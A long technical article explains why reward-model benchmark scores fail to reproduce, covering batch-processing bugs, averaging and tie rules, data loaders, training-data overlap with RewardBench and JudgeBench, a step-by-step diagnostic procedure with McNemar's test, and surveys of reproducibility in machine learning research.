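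Lambert's tests also exposed an error far larger than rounding. He put five copies of one text into a single batch and ran them through a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The five scores should have been identical:

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −1.98 | −2.71 | −2.59 | −2.74 | −2.57 |
| GPT-NeoX | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

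The five copies have the same length, so padding can't be the cause. According to Interconnects, the Transformers library had no working batch processing for DeBERTa but accepted batches without a warning. The scores differ by up to 0.77, so a pair with a margin of 0.5 could be a win or a loss depending on which rows its answers occupied in the batch. Scoring one text at a time avoids the problem. The five-copy test takes a few seconds and works on any reward model, but it can't detect a mistake that affects every row equally.

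### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a way to remove the effect of batch size. Outputs from online services vary mainly because the services process many users' requests together, so the batch size changes with traffic. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that a typical run of a language model rarely involves operations that depend on that order, as Willison recounts.

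The company rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (zhu-weijie, 2025) summarizes the main experiment, in which one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs with the usual kernels and a single output with the new ones. LMSYS then built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models, replacing the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization (a rescaling step between layers).

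The experiment tested generated text, where one changed word can alter everything after it, so its count of 80 different outputs can't be converted into a change in benchmark score. A reward model outputs only a score, and a tiny change in that score affects the benchmark result only when the two responses in a pair have nearly equal scores.

With batch-invariant kernels, Lambert's strong model should get the same total at batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. That total may differ from 753, 759 and 764, because the new kernels add numbers in their own order. The kernels make future scores easier to reproduce if the developer and the person rerunning the benchmark both use them, with the same number format and preferably the same type of GPU. They can't recover an old score that came from other kernels, or correct a model that runs without its soft-capping step.

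For most reruns, it is simpler to use the same batch size as the original evaluation. Someone who evaluates a downloaded reward model can set the batch size, unlike a customer of an online service. The example commands in RewardBench's documentation specify batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the model, so a developer who publishes the full command with the score also discloses the batch size.

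## Scoring rules, dataset versions and overlap with training data

Two evaluators can get identical scores for every answer but publish different percentages if they average the results differently, treat ties differently or use different versions of the test set. A percentage can also reproduce exactly but overstate a reward model's ability if the training data resembled the test set.

### Macro-averages and micro-averages

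Most benchmarks divide their items into categories. A micro-average pools all the items and divides the wins by the total. A macro-average takes the accuracy in each category and averages those percentages with equal weight. For *K* categories with *c*<sub>k</sub> wins among *n*<sub>k</sub> items:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

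The two agree when the categories are equally large or the model is equally accurate in all of them. Otherwise they can even rank two models in opposite orders, as they do on JudgeBench. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, collected 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. Liu and colleagues list category scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M and for o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge. Converted to numbers of pairs, they are:

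| Category | Pairs | Skywork 40M | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 123 (79.9%) | 104 (67.5%) |
| Reasoning | 98 | 77 (78.6%) | 88 (89.8%) |
| Mathematics | 56 | 50 (89.3%) | 49 (87.5%) |
| Coding | 42 | 36 (85.7%) | 42 (100%) |
| Macro-average | | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| Micro-average | 350 | 286 (81.7%) | 283 (80.9%) |

The Skywork model gets three more pairs right but has the lower macro-average. Its advantage is in Knowledge, which has 44% of the pairs but only a quarter of the weight in the macro-average. One Coding pair moves the macro-average by 0.60 points and one Knowledge pair moves it by 0.16, whereas every pair moves the micro-average by 0.29.

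Liu and colleagues published macro-averages for JudgeBench, but the official score is a micro-average, as Zhilin Wang pointed out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang ran the 40M model and got a micro-average of 82%. Anyone who reruns the benchmark with the official rule will therefore get a score more than a point below the published 83.4, even if the weights and code are correct. Comparing 83.4 with o3-mini's 80.9 on JudgeBench's own leaderboard would also overstate the model's lead as 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

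Another JudgeBench rule affects comparisons between language model judges and reward models. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first scores 0%, and one that guesses independently each time averages 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing averages 50%.

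Scores on the original RewardBench are also averaged in two ways. The RewardBench paper includes a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, but the 93.8 that Skywork lists for its first 27B reward model is the plain average of the four core sections. If the model scored 70 on the older sets, its five-section average would be 91.2.

### Ties and better-of-two prompts

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) has a separate scoring rule for its Ties domain, where several answers are right. The rule combines two measurements: whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 6.0, "green" 3.0 and a wrong answer 1.0. The model passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between "green" and the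 wrong answer is 2.0, which is smaller than the spread of 3.0 between "red" and "green".

Because of the second test, passing rewards through a sigmoid function can change this score without changing ordinary accuracy. Some programs apply this function, which squeezes rewards into the range from 0 to 1. The three scores become 0.998, 0.953 and 0.731. Their order is the same, but the gap is now 0.22 and the spread 0.04, so the model passes both tests. Computing the Ties score from saved rewards also requires the weights of the two measurements, which are in the official code but not in the paper's main description.

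Including the Ties domain can change rankings. Ai2's best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores half a point higher overall than the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but without Ties the Llama-based model would lead by 72.1 to 70.4.

The original RewardBench counts an exact tie between a right and a wrong answer as a loss. For chatbots that rate answers from 1 to 10, Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rates every answer 8 would score 25% under this rule and 0% under the old one. Reward models seem to get partial credit too. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 40.3% on the 160 prompts in Precise instruction following, which matches 64.5 wins but no whole number of wins.

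Malik and colleagues tested each chatbot two ways, by having it rate the answers and by showing it all four and having it pick the best, then took the higher score. They did this because nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge, but it slightly favors chatbots over reward models, which get only one attempt. The main ranking doesn't show which method produced each score, so someone rerunning a chatbot may have to try both.

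### Missing and repeated test items

The data loader, the code that feeds items to the model in batches, can change the test set without warning. Loaders written for training often discard an incomplete last batch. With 350 pairs and a batch size of 32, this would drop 30 pairs. Loaders that divide items among several GPUs may repeat some so that each GPU gets the same number. With 350 pairs and eight GPUs, each GPU would get 44 pairs, for a total of 352, so two pairs would count twice.

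The documented mismatches on RewardBench have other causes, but repeated or dropped pairs could still change a score. Repeating two pairs could move the Skywork model's 81.7% by at most 0.5 points. Dropping 30 pairs could give anything from 80.0% to 89.4%, depending on which were dropped. The error is largest when the file is sorted by category. If Coding came last, only 12 Coding pairs would remain, and each would count for 2.1 points of the macro-average.

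A score can also fail to reproduce because the benchmark changed between versions. Malik and colleagues list 475 prompts for Factuality, but they also describe 213 items with natural answers and 269 with deliberately induced errors, which adds up to 482. If an earlier version had seven more prompts, a model that scores 84.6% on the current set could have scored up to 1.2 points lower on the old one. That would change its final score by at most 0.2 points, since Factuality is one of six domains.

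### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

In 2024, the maintainers of RewardBench told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in its training data might overlap with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) traces these prompts to Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its creators gave Llama 3.1 405B Instruct only the opening of a conversation and had it write both the user's question and the answer. The maintainers suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model was repeating them. Some RewardBench prompts come from widely used training sets, so Skywork could have picked them up without anyone copying the benchmark.

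The maintainers supplied a script that looks for long runs of identical words, from 7 to 13 words in length. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other popular preference datasets:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

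Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its training dataset to make version 0.2, which it recommends for anyone who evaluates on RewardBench. The removal eliminated most of the matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still have a match, down from 673.

Skywork then retrained both reward models on the smaller dataset. The first five rows below come from the 2024 paper, and the last combines results from Malik and colleagues with one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper:

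| | 8B v0.1 | 8B v0.2 | 27B v0.1 | 27B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| RewardBench average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

The scores rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points after the overlap was removed, whereas they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The 2024 paper suggests that the removed pairs may have expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels. The rise could also be due to chance, since differences of this size are common between training runs.

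Most RewardBench 2 prompts were unpublished, so a model that owed its RewardBench score to familiar prompts should do comparatively badly there. Both v0.1 models do slightly better than their replacements, so the removed pairs seem to have done little to inflate the original scores. The remaining matches could still have helped both versions, but Skywork also retrained without any matching prompts and got almost the same results.

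The published section scores for the 27B v0.2 model also differ, although the averages nearly match. Skywork's project page lists an average of 94.4 and the paper lists 94.3, but the page gives 91.9 for Chat Hard and the paper gives 89.9, a difference of nine items. Lower Safety and Reasoning scores on the page almost cancel out this difference in the average. A rerun that matches the average may therefore disagree with the published results in every section.

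Developers can also raise a benchmark score without any overlap by choosing training data that suits the benchmark. After the first release, Skywork filtered its 80,000 pairs down to 66,000 and reached 96.3 with the 27B model. Adding 20,000 selected pairs raised the score to 96.8. Skywork did not release these models at the time, and according to the 2024 paper, it is unclear whether the gains reflect overfitting or a better reward signal. Such choices spread to other developers' models. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data.

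### Zhilin Wang's JudgeBench test

Skywork's second series raised the question again, but Skywork did not release the data, so outsiders could not search it for test prompts. In July 2025, Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench's 154 Knowledge pairs. These questions are multiple choice, and each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer should still contain its chosen letter once, so a reward model that judges the content should do as well as before.

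Wang tested five Skywork models with about 8 billion weights each. The table converts the published percentages to numbers of pairs, which are approximate for v0.1 because its percentages don't correspond to whole pairs. Random guessing would get 77 pairs right on average, so the last column divides each model's drop in correct pairs by the amount its original count exceeded 77.

| Reward model | Before | After | Drop in points | Share of lead over guessing lost |
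|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 124 (80.5%) | 103 (66.9%) | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 115 (74.7%) | 108 (70.1%) | 4.6 | 18% |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 107 (69.5%) | 98 (63.6%) | 5.9 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 90 (58.5%) | 82 (53.0%) | 5.5 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 92 (59.7%) | 83 (53.9%) | 5.8 | 60% |

The original scores largely reproduce. Wang's results for the three V2 models are within three pairs of the 123, 118 and 108 in Skywork's paper. But the 40M model scored nine pairs higher than the recommended V2 model before the edit and five pairs lower after it. Wang concludes that the 40M model is substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other four models.

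Sampling error matters here, unlike in a plain rerun, because the conclusion is about questions of this kind in general. The 40M model lost 21 pairs on balance. If *b* pairs went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Wang published only totals, so only the difference between *b* and *c* is known. The standard error is 2.8 points if no pair went from wrong to right, and about 5 if the results before and after were unrelated. Either way, a drop of 13.6 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 40M model fell 9.1 points further than the recommended V2 model, but this comparison is less certain. The standard error of that difference is between 3 and 7 points if the two models' changes are independent.

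The drops in the other models also make the result harder to interpret. Skywork released v0.1 in September 2024, a month before the JudgeBench paper appeared, so its drop is unlikely to come from training on JudgeBench. The edit probably makes the pairs harder. Five repeated letters near the end of an answer may help a reward model identify the final choice, since the model produces its score there. A model that used this cue well would lose more from the edit, and the 40M model lost a smaller share of its accuracy above chance than either of the 2024 models did. It still lost a much larger share than the recommended V2 model, which has the same base model and lacks only the extra pairs with swapped labels.

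Wang considers several ways training could have produced such a result. Skywork may have selected public data that suited the benchmarks. Test items may have entered the training data paraphrased or with the answer choices shuffled, so a search for identical words would miss them. A milder possibility is that some training data used the same five-letter instruction with different questions, so the model learned the format without seeing any test item.

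Wang also hypothesizes that the preference data interacted with something in Llama 3.1. He writes that the Llama-based model beats the newer Qwen3 8B by 13.4 points on the benchmark RM-Bench and by 10 on JudgeBench after training on the same data. Those gaps match the 40M model, which had additional training data. The gaps between the two models that did share their training data are smaller but still large, at 10.2 and 6.6 points.

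Wang is the lead author of the work behind a competing reward model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which averages 71.6 across seven benchmarks in Skywork's comparison, against 88.6 for the 40M model. He also led the creation of HelpSteer2, a dataset in Skywork's 2024 training mix. Anyone can repeat his test, because the weights and JudgeBench are public. He calls its design imperfect and says the 40M model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. He also objected that Skywork's paper had no test of the models in RLHF, but a version of the paper now refers to RLHF experiments and human evaluation in an appendix.

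RewardBench flagged models with known contamination. Wang argues that such a flag alone rewards developers for hiding their data, since outsiders can find an overlap only in data they can search. He proposes that leaderboards label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed, and that some benchmarks keep their test data private.

### Rewriting the test items

Wang's approach works on a larger scale too. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better, and tested ten leading reward models. Some changes use fixed templates, some imitate typing errors or paraphrases, and some exploit features of the code, math and safety items. The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 range from no loss to a nearly complete reversal:

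| Change to the items | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around the prompt and answers | 91% | 92% |
| One word deleted from the prompt and each answer | 91% | 89% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in math items | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of the right code, "# good" after the wrong | 93% | 22% |

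The math result is the most similar to Wang's. In every RewardBench math item, the right answer appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "# Answer" heading, so a model could score 100% by always preferring the boxed answer. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell by about 22 points. A model that relied only on the box would have fallen to 0%, so this model's choices depended mostly on content and partly on format.

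A drop in accuracy shows that a model is sensitive to wording or format, but not that it saw the test items in training. Some of the changes may alter the meaning, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. The comments in the code are deliberately misleading, and a reader who trusted them would make the same mistakes.

Two of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested scored well below their published results even on the original items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got 79%, although its published section scores range from 89.9 to 98.1. No weighted average of those sections could be below 89.9, so averaging cannot explain the gap. Attention code without soft-capping is one possible cause. Dorka's smaller model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, got 71%, compared with published section scores of 89.7 to 95.8. Its accuracy rose to 83% when Wu and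 colleagues appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both answers, which suggests a fault in how the model was run. The drops they measured on altered items are therefore unreliable for these two models.

Wu and colleagues also report that the best of the seven models that output a score directly loses first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the seven get 92% on the full original set and a fourth gets 91%, so small disturbances are enough to reorder them.

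Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model more robust by adding a training penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. This cut the average drop on Chat Hard from 16.6 to 8.7 points and also helped with changes unlike paraphrases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* has since used the same set of changes to compare training methods on models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

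The more robust model has the lower benchmark score. It gets 66.4% on the original Chat Hard items, compared with 70.6% for a model trained without the penalty, but it leads by 57.7% to 54.1% on the altered items. Wu and colleagues then used both models to choose among 64 answers to each prompt. A language model judge preferred the robust model's choices more often, with a win rate of 59% in the most favorable setting. Someone choosing by RewardBench score would have picked the other model, even though both scores were correct.

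## How to find the cause of a mismatch

Like the original evaluation, a rerun loads files, builds a string, converts it to token IDs, scores each answer and computes an average. Comparing the two runs at each stage, starting with the easiest to check, shows where they diverge.

| Compare | Agreement rules out | Disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit hash and file hashes | Different weights, tokenizer files or custom code | A replaced model, another revision or a later edit |
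| 2. Formatted string for one item | A different template or item text | A wrong template, an added system prompt or another dataset version |
| 3. Token numbers for that item | Different tokenizer settings, for this item | BOS tokens (start of the list), truncation or EOS (end), pre-tokenization (middle) |
| 4. Raw score of that item at batch size 1 | Different attention code, precision or reading position, for this item | Package versions, number format, custom code or the wrong output of several |
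| 5. Scores of all items | Different padding, batching or test items | A cause that depends on which items differ |
| 6. Average recomputed from the item results | A different scoring rule | Section weights, ties or missing sections |

The first three steps need no GPU. If the developer published no string or token numbers, the evaluator can run the official tool with the developer's command and print them. The result is a reconstruction and doesn't prove what happened in the original run.

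### From the files to one score

The hash check should cover every file the script loads, since the missing BOS token in QRM-Gemma-2-27B came from custom code, not the weights. It should use the hashes published with the score, because matching the repository's current hashes shows only that the download worked.

The string should be printed with spaces and line breaks visible, because a template's name is not enough to identify the text. In RewardBench's documentation on PyPI, the sample results record for the Beaver cost model has "tokenizer" in the template field, but the example command for the same model selects a template called "pku-align". Someone who follows the command may therefore send the model different text from what the recorded run used. According to Interconnects, the user who reported the batch-size problem to RewardBench's maintainers had chosen a third option, "raw".

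Evaluators should compare the full list of token IDs for both a long item and a short one, because a short item can't reveal truncation.

At the fourth step, a small difference may come from rounding. Near 5, bfloat16 stores only multiples of 1/32, so 5.19 and 5.16 are neighbouring values. A difference of 0.9 needs another explanation, and the evaluator should look for it by changing one setting at a time, starting with the package versions. Changing those solved ShikaiChen's FlashAttention problem. If the score matches, the evaluator should score the same item in a batch with longer texts before starting a full run. A large change in the score suggests a problem with padding or batch processing.

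### Comparing all the items

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many items, if as many items go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and studies them in compressed language models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of a test's 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed.

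Let *b* be the number of items that only the published run gets right, and *c* the number that only the rerun gets right. The gap in accuracy depends on *b* − *c*, while the amount of disagreement is *b* + *c*. McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the flips favour one direction by more than chance would explain. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the version with a small correction for whole-number counts:

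$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If flips in both directions are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Items on which the runs agree don't enter the formula.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, published the counts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 items from six tests. The χ² values below apply the formula to their counts:

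| Change from the original run | Right to wrong (*b*) | Wrong to right (*c*) | Items flipped | Change in accuracy | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.05 |
| Another type of GPU | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.05 |
| 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 17.2 |

The two 8-bit versions flip almost equally many items, but only the attention change clearly lowers accuracy. Judging by the averages alone, an evaluator would think that the version with 8-bit weights and activations had reproduced the original run. A low χ² would not reveal the mismatch either, because the test measures only whether more items flip in one direction than in the other. Evaluators looking for a fault should therefore check *b* + *c*, the total number of flips, first.

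Evaluators also need to know how many flips are normal. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution. There were no flips among the 19,741 items in four other tests, where the software compares the probabilities of fixed answers, which is closer to what a reward model does. Switching to another type of GPU flipped 288 of those 19,741 items, or 1.5%. A reward model may be more or less sensitive, depending on how many of its margins lie near zero. Evaluators can measure the normal flip rate by running the unchanged model with other batch sizes and row orders, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does.

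Total scores don't show how many pairs flipped between runs, which affects whether noise could explain a difference. In RewardBench's batch-size tests, the strong model had 11 extra wins. If 11 pairs flipped from losses to wins and none flipped back, χ² is 9.1, which is hard to attribute to noise that is equally likely to flip a pair either way. If 20 flipped to wins and 9 to losses, χ² is 3.4, which such noise could explain.

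Reward models also give raw scores, which can expose a fault before any verdict flips. The pattern of the differences narrows down the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small differences throughout, flips only at margins near zero | Rounding |
| Large differences only for long texts | Truncation or a length limit |
| Differences that change when the items are reordered | Padding, reading position or faulty batch processing |
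| Large differences for nearly every item | Template, special tokens, attention code or another checkpoint |
| Same scores, opposite verdicts | A reversed sign or swapped labels |
| Items without a counterpart | The data loader or another dataset version |

The evaluator should match items by an identifier or a hash of the prompt, not by row number. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public suite of language model benchmarks, and compared the results with the official ones. On one test the two runs had no examples in common, even though both followed the same recipe. The cause was a change in row order in the data-processing software.

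If the developer didn't publish item-level results, someone else may have. Stanford AIMS Lab's database has them for 188 models or other test subjects on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The database records the credit for each item (1, 0 or a fraction for a tie), so it can be used to find items whose result flipped, but not to measure how much the model's scores shifted.

### Recomputing the average

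If the item results agree and the percentages don't, the difference lies in the arithmetic. The sample record for the Beaver cost model shows how large it can be. The model gets 29.5% on 447 mathematics items and between 54.9% and 70.7% on six programming sets of 164 items each. Three ways of averaging give three scores for the Reasoning section:

| Rule | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming weighted equally (RewardBench's rule) | 46.7% |
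| All wins divided by all items | 53.1% |
| Plain average of the seven sets | 58.9% |

This step takes seconds when the developer has published item results, so in that case it makes sense to do it first.

For language models that act as judges, the rule that software uses to extract a verdict from their text also needs checking. Singh changed only the extraction rule on a set of school mathematics problems, and one model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with the same outputs.

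### A five-point gap, worked through

In this hypothetical example, a developer reports 85.0% on 1,000 pairs, but a rerun gets 80.0%. The file hashes match those published with the score. The string, 60 token IDs and score of 3.42 for the model card's short example also match. The weights and template therefore seem correct, as does the attention code, at least for short texts.

The developer also published the score of every answer, so the evaluator compares them and sorts the pairs by the length of the longer text:

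| Longer text in the pair | Pairs | Right in published run | Right in rerun | *b* | *c* | Largest score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,048 tokens | 820 | 697 | 697 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Over 2,048 tokens | 180 | 153 | 103 | 63 | 13 | 11.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 800 | 64 | 14 | 11.4 |

For the whole set, χ² is 49²/78, or 30.8, so balanced noise is not a plausible explanation. The problem is concentrated in the 180 long pairs, which contain 76 of the 78 flips in the table.

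The evaluator prints the token numbers for one of those pairs and finds that the longer list stops at exactly 2,048 tokens, in the middle of a sentence. The rerun's script had a default limit of 2,048, while the developer's command set it to 4,096. With the limit raised to 4,096, the rerun gets 849 pairs right. Two wins have become losses and one loss has become a win, all with margins below 0.06, which is consistent with rounding.

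Without the developer's item scores, the evaluator could still have noticed that accuracy was 85% on short pairs and 57% on long ones, but could not have told from the rerun alone whether the long pairs were simply harder.

### What to publish with a score

A developer can make these comparisons possible by publishing five things:

- **Hashes:** the full commit hashes of the model and dataset, and a SHA-256 hash of every file used, including tokenizer files and custom code.
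- **Versions:** the evaluation tool, Transformers, PyTorch and FlashAttention, along with the type and number of GPUs.
- **The exact command:** including the template, batch size, length limit and number format, even where these are defaults.
- **A reference input:** its formatted string, token numbers and reward at batch size 1. A second, long input would also test truncation.
- **All per-item scores:** an identifier, the raw score of each answer and the credit awarded, with the script that computes the average.

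RewardBench supports part of this. The sample record in its documentation contains the model's name and type, the template setting and the accuracy on 23 subsets, but no commit hash, batch size or library versions. Users can also upload the scores and correctness of individual items, which would allow the fifth comparison. Ai2 maintains Docker images, which package the software needed for an evaluation, but it rebuilds them automatically whenever the main code changes. An image's name therefore doesn't identify a fixed version, just as a model's name doesn't without a commit hash.

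*FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026), a cooking benchmark from August 2026, has a much fuller record than RewardBench. Chen and Hayretci asked 27 language models to choose three out of eight ingredients in each of 534 tasks. A fixed program had already scored all 56 possible choices in each task. The release includes the prompts, those scores, the raw responses, the provider that served each model, and hashes for the task sets and responses. A verification program rebuilds the leaderboard from these files without contacting any provider, so anyone can check every step after the models' responses. Rerunning the models may not produce the same responses, because they run on commercial services that can change. RewardBench has a thin sample record, but anyone can rerun a reward model whose weights are public.

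Few developers publish item-level results. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with item-level outputs for the tests in question. A file of these outputs takes up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items. *Every Eval Ever* offers a standard format with fields for the software version and the item file's checksum and row count. But even in the project's own collection, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown for about 98% of results.

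Publishing test items lets developers train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats this problem as manageable and argues for releasing item data by default. For a private test set, a developer could publish item identifiers and reward scores without the text, which would still let others run McNemar's test.

### Faults the procedure cannot detect

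Two runs can agree in every comparison and still give a wrong score, because comparing them doesn't reveal problems they share. Both may use the same wrong template or mislabelled test items, or the model's training data may overlap with the benchmark. Checking the template requires the training code or the developer's account of the input format.

The error may also be in the published run. On one HELM test, Batzner and colleagues found that the official outputs of Pythia, a family of open language models, were empty and had scored zero, while their own rerun produced text. They could see this because the outputs had been saved. With only a percentage to compare, they might have looked for a mistake in their rerun instead. Even item-level records aren't always enough to identify the cause if nobody saved the details of how the model ran.

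The comparison software can also have bugs. Singh's first version failed to read many result files and recorded these failures as errors in how others had reported their results. Fixing this and a second error increased the number of usable comparisons by 44%.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how it was made. Chen and Hayretci can specify exactly which program scored FlavourBench's answers, but they could not recover the training run, random seed or source code version that produced that program. Likewise, a reward model's hash can't show that the weights came from the published training recipe.

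## How often machine learning results reproduce

Users discovered and posted about most of the reward model mismatches described so far. Nobody counted the reruns that matched, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often. To measure a rate, researchers have to choose a set of papers or checkpoints first and then try to reproduce all of them. Several groups have done this for machine learning in general.

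### Early counts and the NeurIPS checklist

In 2019, Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 162 of them (64%). In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay in The Gradient, he explains why he avoided the code. He thinks a paper should contain what readers need to obtain its results, and the authors' code may have bugs that improved those results, in which case rerunning it would repeat the error.

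NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, started a reproducibility programme in the same year, with a checklist on which authors state whether they provide code, data and experimental details. Three other leading conferences had introduced checklists by 2023, according to Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to examine the documentation of 56,800 papers from five conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. The share grew by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019 and by 5.8 points a year afterwards, so the checklists can explain only part of the rise. NeurIPS has since made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference. The track accepts papers that test published claims, including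 papers that fail to confirm the claims, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of highly cited studies, using the original materials where they could. They fully or partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone (33%).

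Coakley and colleagues applied those two percentages to all five conferences. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers had open code and data, and another 27% had open data only, which gives an estimated reproduction rate of

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Nobody reran the experiments in the papers behind these estimates. The 86% rate comes from seven papers and has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 97%. If the rate were 49%, the estimate for 2024 would fall from 64% to about 40%.

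### Reruns of recent conference papers

AI agents that write and run code have made it practical to test many more papers. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, found the lowest success rate. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. It completed full reruns of 105 papers, reproducing more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of them and more than 40% in 34.

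Some of SAI's reruns produced different numbers, but others failed because of missing files, broken software dependencies or incomplete instructions. Several papers relied on public models that had since gone offline. The result therefore doesn't mean that 97 of the 105 papers reported wrong numbers. Full reruns were also expensive, at a median of about $8,900 per paper.

A 19-day event run by Hugging Face covered more papers from the same conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It classed 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a reason to be careful with any single failed attempt.

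Some reproducibility problems can be found without running any code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of the 87 papers with released code, only 8 had code for every result the agent traced. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

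### Five people per result in ReproBridge

For ReproBridge (November 2026), Wang and colleagues randomly drew 50 papers from 241 ICML 2026 papers that had code and experiments, then dropped 14 that lacked files, needed too much computing power or depended on closed models. They took 1,463 results from the main tables of the remaining 36 papers. Five people, helped by coding agents, then tried to reproduce each result on separate servers, starting from the same commit.

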